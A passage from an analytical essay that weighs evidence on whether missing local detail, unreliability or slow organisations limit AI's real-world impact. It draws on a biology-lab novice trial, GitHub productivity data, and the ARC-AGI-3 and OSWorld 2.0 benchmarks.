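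Replying to Lee about trial and error, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that a smarter designer could choose a design that works even if some of the measurements are wrong, much as toy bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. That could avoid many trials in engineering problems with lots of acceptable solutions, but it would help less with finding out what customers want.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main limits lie outside the AI system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a long chain of steps between a new capability and its effects on the world. Narayanan uses software as an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is a product based on it. Early adopters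 then make simple apps for themselves, and finally, as people adapt more widely, software becomes highly personal. Each step has its own delays. A capable model may be too unreliable for a product, users need time to learn what it is good for, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor have discussed the charge that their view is almost a tautology. It would be if every delay counted in its favour, but they predict that AI's broad effects will take decades, and rapid effects across many industries would count against that. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens accepts that models are less reliable than their abilities suggest and that technologies spread slowly, but rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about how long the delays will last.

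### Could a better learner overcome the detail?

The writer Venkatesh Rao reverses Salvatier's title in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?* His example is a video of a stormy sea on a rocky coast, produced by code short enough to fit in a 280-character post, without a camera or an AI model. The video therefore arguably contains no more information than the code.

Rao answers his question with a no, with complications, and notes that the code also relies on a library of other code. The example shows that some apparent richness comes from a simple rule, which a mind could learn instead of memorising every wave. But while viewers will accept any sea that looks plausible, a ship's pilot has to know where the rocks are off one real coast, and no short program can supply their positions unless somebody has charted them.

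Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is a more direct reply to arguments like Lee's. Forethought accepts that today's training methods need far too many examples to learn every job in the economy. It expects AI systems to automate AI research first, and then to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Learning methods usually transfer well to new subjects, even though a trained network often fails outside its own. The AlphaZero method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control.

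Collecting the examples such a learner needs would be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would hold about 300 years of experience. Learning skills specific to one job would be slower, because the AI would have to shadow the person in that job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the burst of software progress.

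The argument depends heavily on that burst coming first. Forethought concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are few recorded examples of skills such as good research judgement. It is also unsure whether training from scratch will ever need as few examples as human learning, though it lists other ways to learn from few examples, such as making models better at learning from what they read while they work.

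The figure of 300 years also overstates how much the recordings would cover. None lasts longer than four months, so they would miss most of a farming year and would rarely show how a decision turned out two years later. Companies may refuse to hand over their records, since private knowledge often gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts could solve this by giving each company its own version of the AI, but acknowledges that learning would then be slower than if companies pooled their data.

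Fast learning also doesn't supply knowledge that nobody has yet. A better learner might have inferred more from each of Edison's filaments and tried fewer of them, but it would still have had to wait to see how long each one burned.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By 2025, language models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models also helped beginners do laboratory work.

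The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the web and the leading models of mid-2025, while the other 76 could use only the web. Participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of three core tasks.

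| | Web and models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. At that completion rate, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't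 rule out a moderate benefit.

It is less clear that missing detail was the reason. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that beginners needed to see the work done. But the results for individual tasks are partly evidence against this explanation. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. They did worse on a task that involved assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials. A computer could in principle have worked out the right answers without any lab work.

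The participants may also have used the models badly. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Comparisons between tasks are only suggestive, because participants chose what to work on and had to finish some tasks before they could start others.

### More code, but not many more releases

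Software should be an easier test for AI because the work is digital and developers adopted the tools early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

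The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into the main version, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
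|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall but changed little on one of them. Total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not rise on any of the four.

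They attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight in the formula economists use for research laboratories, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise the output of the next stage by only about 26 per cent.

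The study is observational, so if developers adopt an AI tool just before a busy period, the tool could look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Counting releases may also understate the benefit, since one release can contain more improvements than another, and the data contain little information about quality. Other evidence on coding agents is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced developers became 19 per cent less productive with them, and studies that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

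The results fit the practical claim about detail, but they fit other explanations equally well. Reviewers may know things about users and old systems that the model doesn't. They may also be catching the model's careless errors, or the number of reviewers may not have changed.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The most striking evidence against the practical claim comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of each action. The games don't rely on language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that play these games, the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a person seeing the game for the first time. Extra actions lower the score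 steeply, and later levels count for more.

Frontier models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

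A fair comparison between Astra and earlier models uses the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 per cent with the 99.9 per cent Astra scored on a different harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much an existing model could gain from better handling of its memory. Such changes can't explain the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, because both models used the same harness.

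Astra also needed little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions on each level as its human baseline. With the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

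This supports Forethought's view that a model can learn quickly while it works, even if its original training took enormous amounts of data. But Astra used a lot of computation to do so. The standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra seems to have made up for limited experience by reasoning more, which works when a few observations are enough to work out the rules.

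Each ARC Prize game has a small set of fixed rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the player sees it immediately. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Developers can also study 25 public games, so the format is familiar even if the test games are new, and training on data chosen to resemble a benchmark can raise scores. Astra's result is strong evidence that models can discover rules nobody taught them, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would do at work where the difficulty lies in hundreds of separate facts that follow from no rule.

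### Long tasks on an ordinary computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, comes closer to ordinary work. It has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an outdated website. It must read the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, find an employee detail in an old report, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

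The best agent in June 2026, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the new tasks, with an average partial score of 54.8 per cent. The same model had scored 83.5 per cent on the earlier OSWorld benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They used less than 7 per cent of their effort to find and fix their own mistakes.

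Even a small error rate can make an agent fail most long tasks, but occasional random slips can't be this agent's main problem. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent that passed each one with a probability of 94 per cent, independently of the others, would complete about a fifth of the tasks, close to the actual result, but its partial score would be about 94 per cent. The real agent earned only about 43 per cent of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. Its failures were larger and came in clusters, as we would expect if one missed fact or forgotten instruction spoils much of what follows, or if some tasks are much harder than others.

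*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents struggled most when a task depended on hidden information that they had to recover. This seems to support the practical claim about detail, but only partly, because the information was available either on the computer or from a simulated user who would answer questions. An employee who had never seen the company's files could still have found it. The agents were weak at looking for local detail and keeping track of it, which better training might fix without data from that particular workplace.

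### Missing detail, unreliability or slow organisations?

A gap between test scores and useful results can have at least three causes: the model lacks facts about the situation, it has the facts but makes too many mistakes, or it does the job well but the organisation around it hasn't adapted. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers could distinguish between them by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results.

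| Test | Missing detail | Unreliability | Slow organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same task many times | The same failure recurs | Some attempts succeed and others fail | Nearly all attempts succeed |
| Give the model an experienced worker's notes | Success rises sharply | Success changes little | Success was already high |
| Add a checker with no extra information and allow another attempt | Success changes little | Success rises sharply | Success was already high |
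| Give the same model to an old company and to a new one built around it | Neither gains much | Neither gains much | The new company gains far more |

Repeating a task is easy, but repetition alone can't show why a model fails. A model may fail in the same way every time because it lacks a general skill or because it lacks a local fact, and only the experienced worker's notes can show which. The causes can also combine. For example, if a company refuses to share its records, the model lacks detail because of an organisational decision.

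Researchers could apply these tests to the existing studies. On OSWorld 2.0, they could put the hidden facts in the instructions. If the agents then completed most tasks, the obstacle was finding those facts, but if they still forgot constraints and skipped checks, it was unreliability. In the laboratory study, a third group could get the same models along with recordings of an expert demonstrating each technique.

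In software, a company could pick low-risk projects at random and release their AI-written changes after automated tests, without waiting for human review. If releases rose and faults did not, review had been the bottleneck. If faults rose, the company could check what share of them a reviewer could have caught only with knowledge from outside the code. A large share would be good evidence for the practical claim about detail.

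The most direct test of that claim is to improve the model and leave its local information unchanged. If local detail is the limit, a much more capable model should do only slightly better. OSWorld 2.0 suits this test because every model starts with the same files and messages. XLANG Lab expects progress on it to depend more on better memory and more careful checking than on larger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the best in the world at using a computer, but a fair comparison with the 20.6 per cent from June would need the same 108 tasks and the same strict scoring. A later paper, *RSIAgent* (2026), uses an 82-task subset, so its results can't provide that comparison. Researchers would also have to check that the newer model hadn't trained on close copies of the tasks, because that training would have given it the detail the test is meant to withhold.
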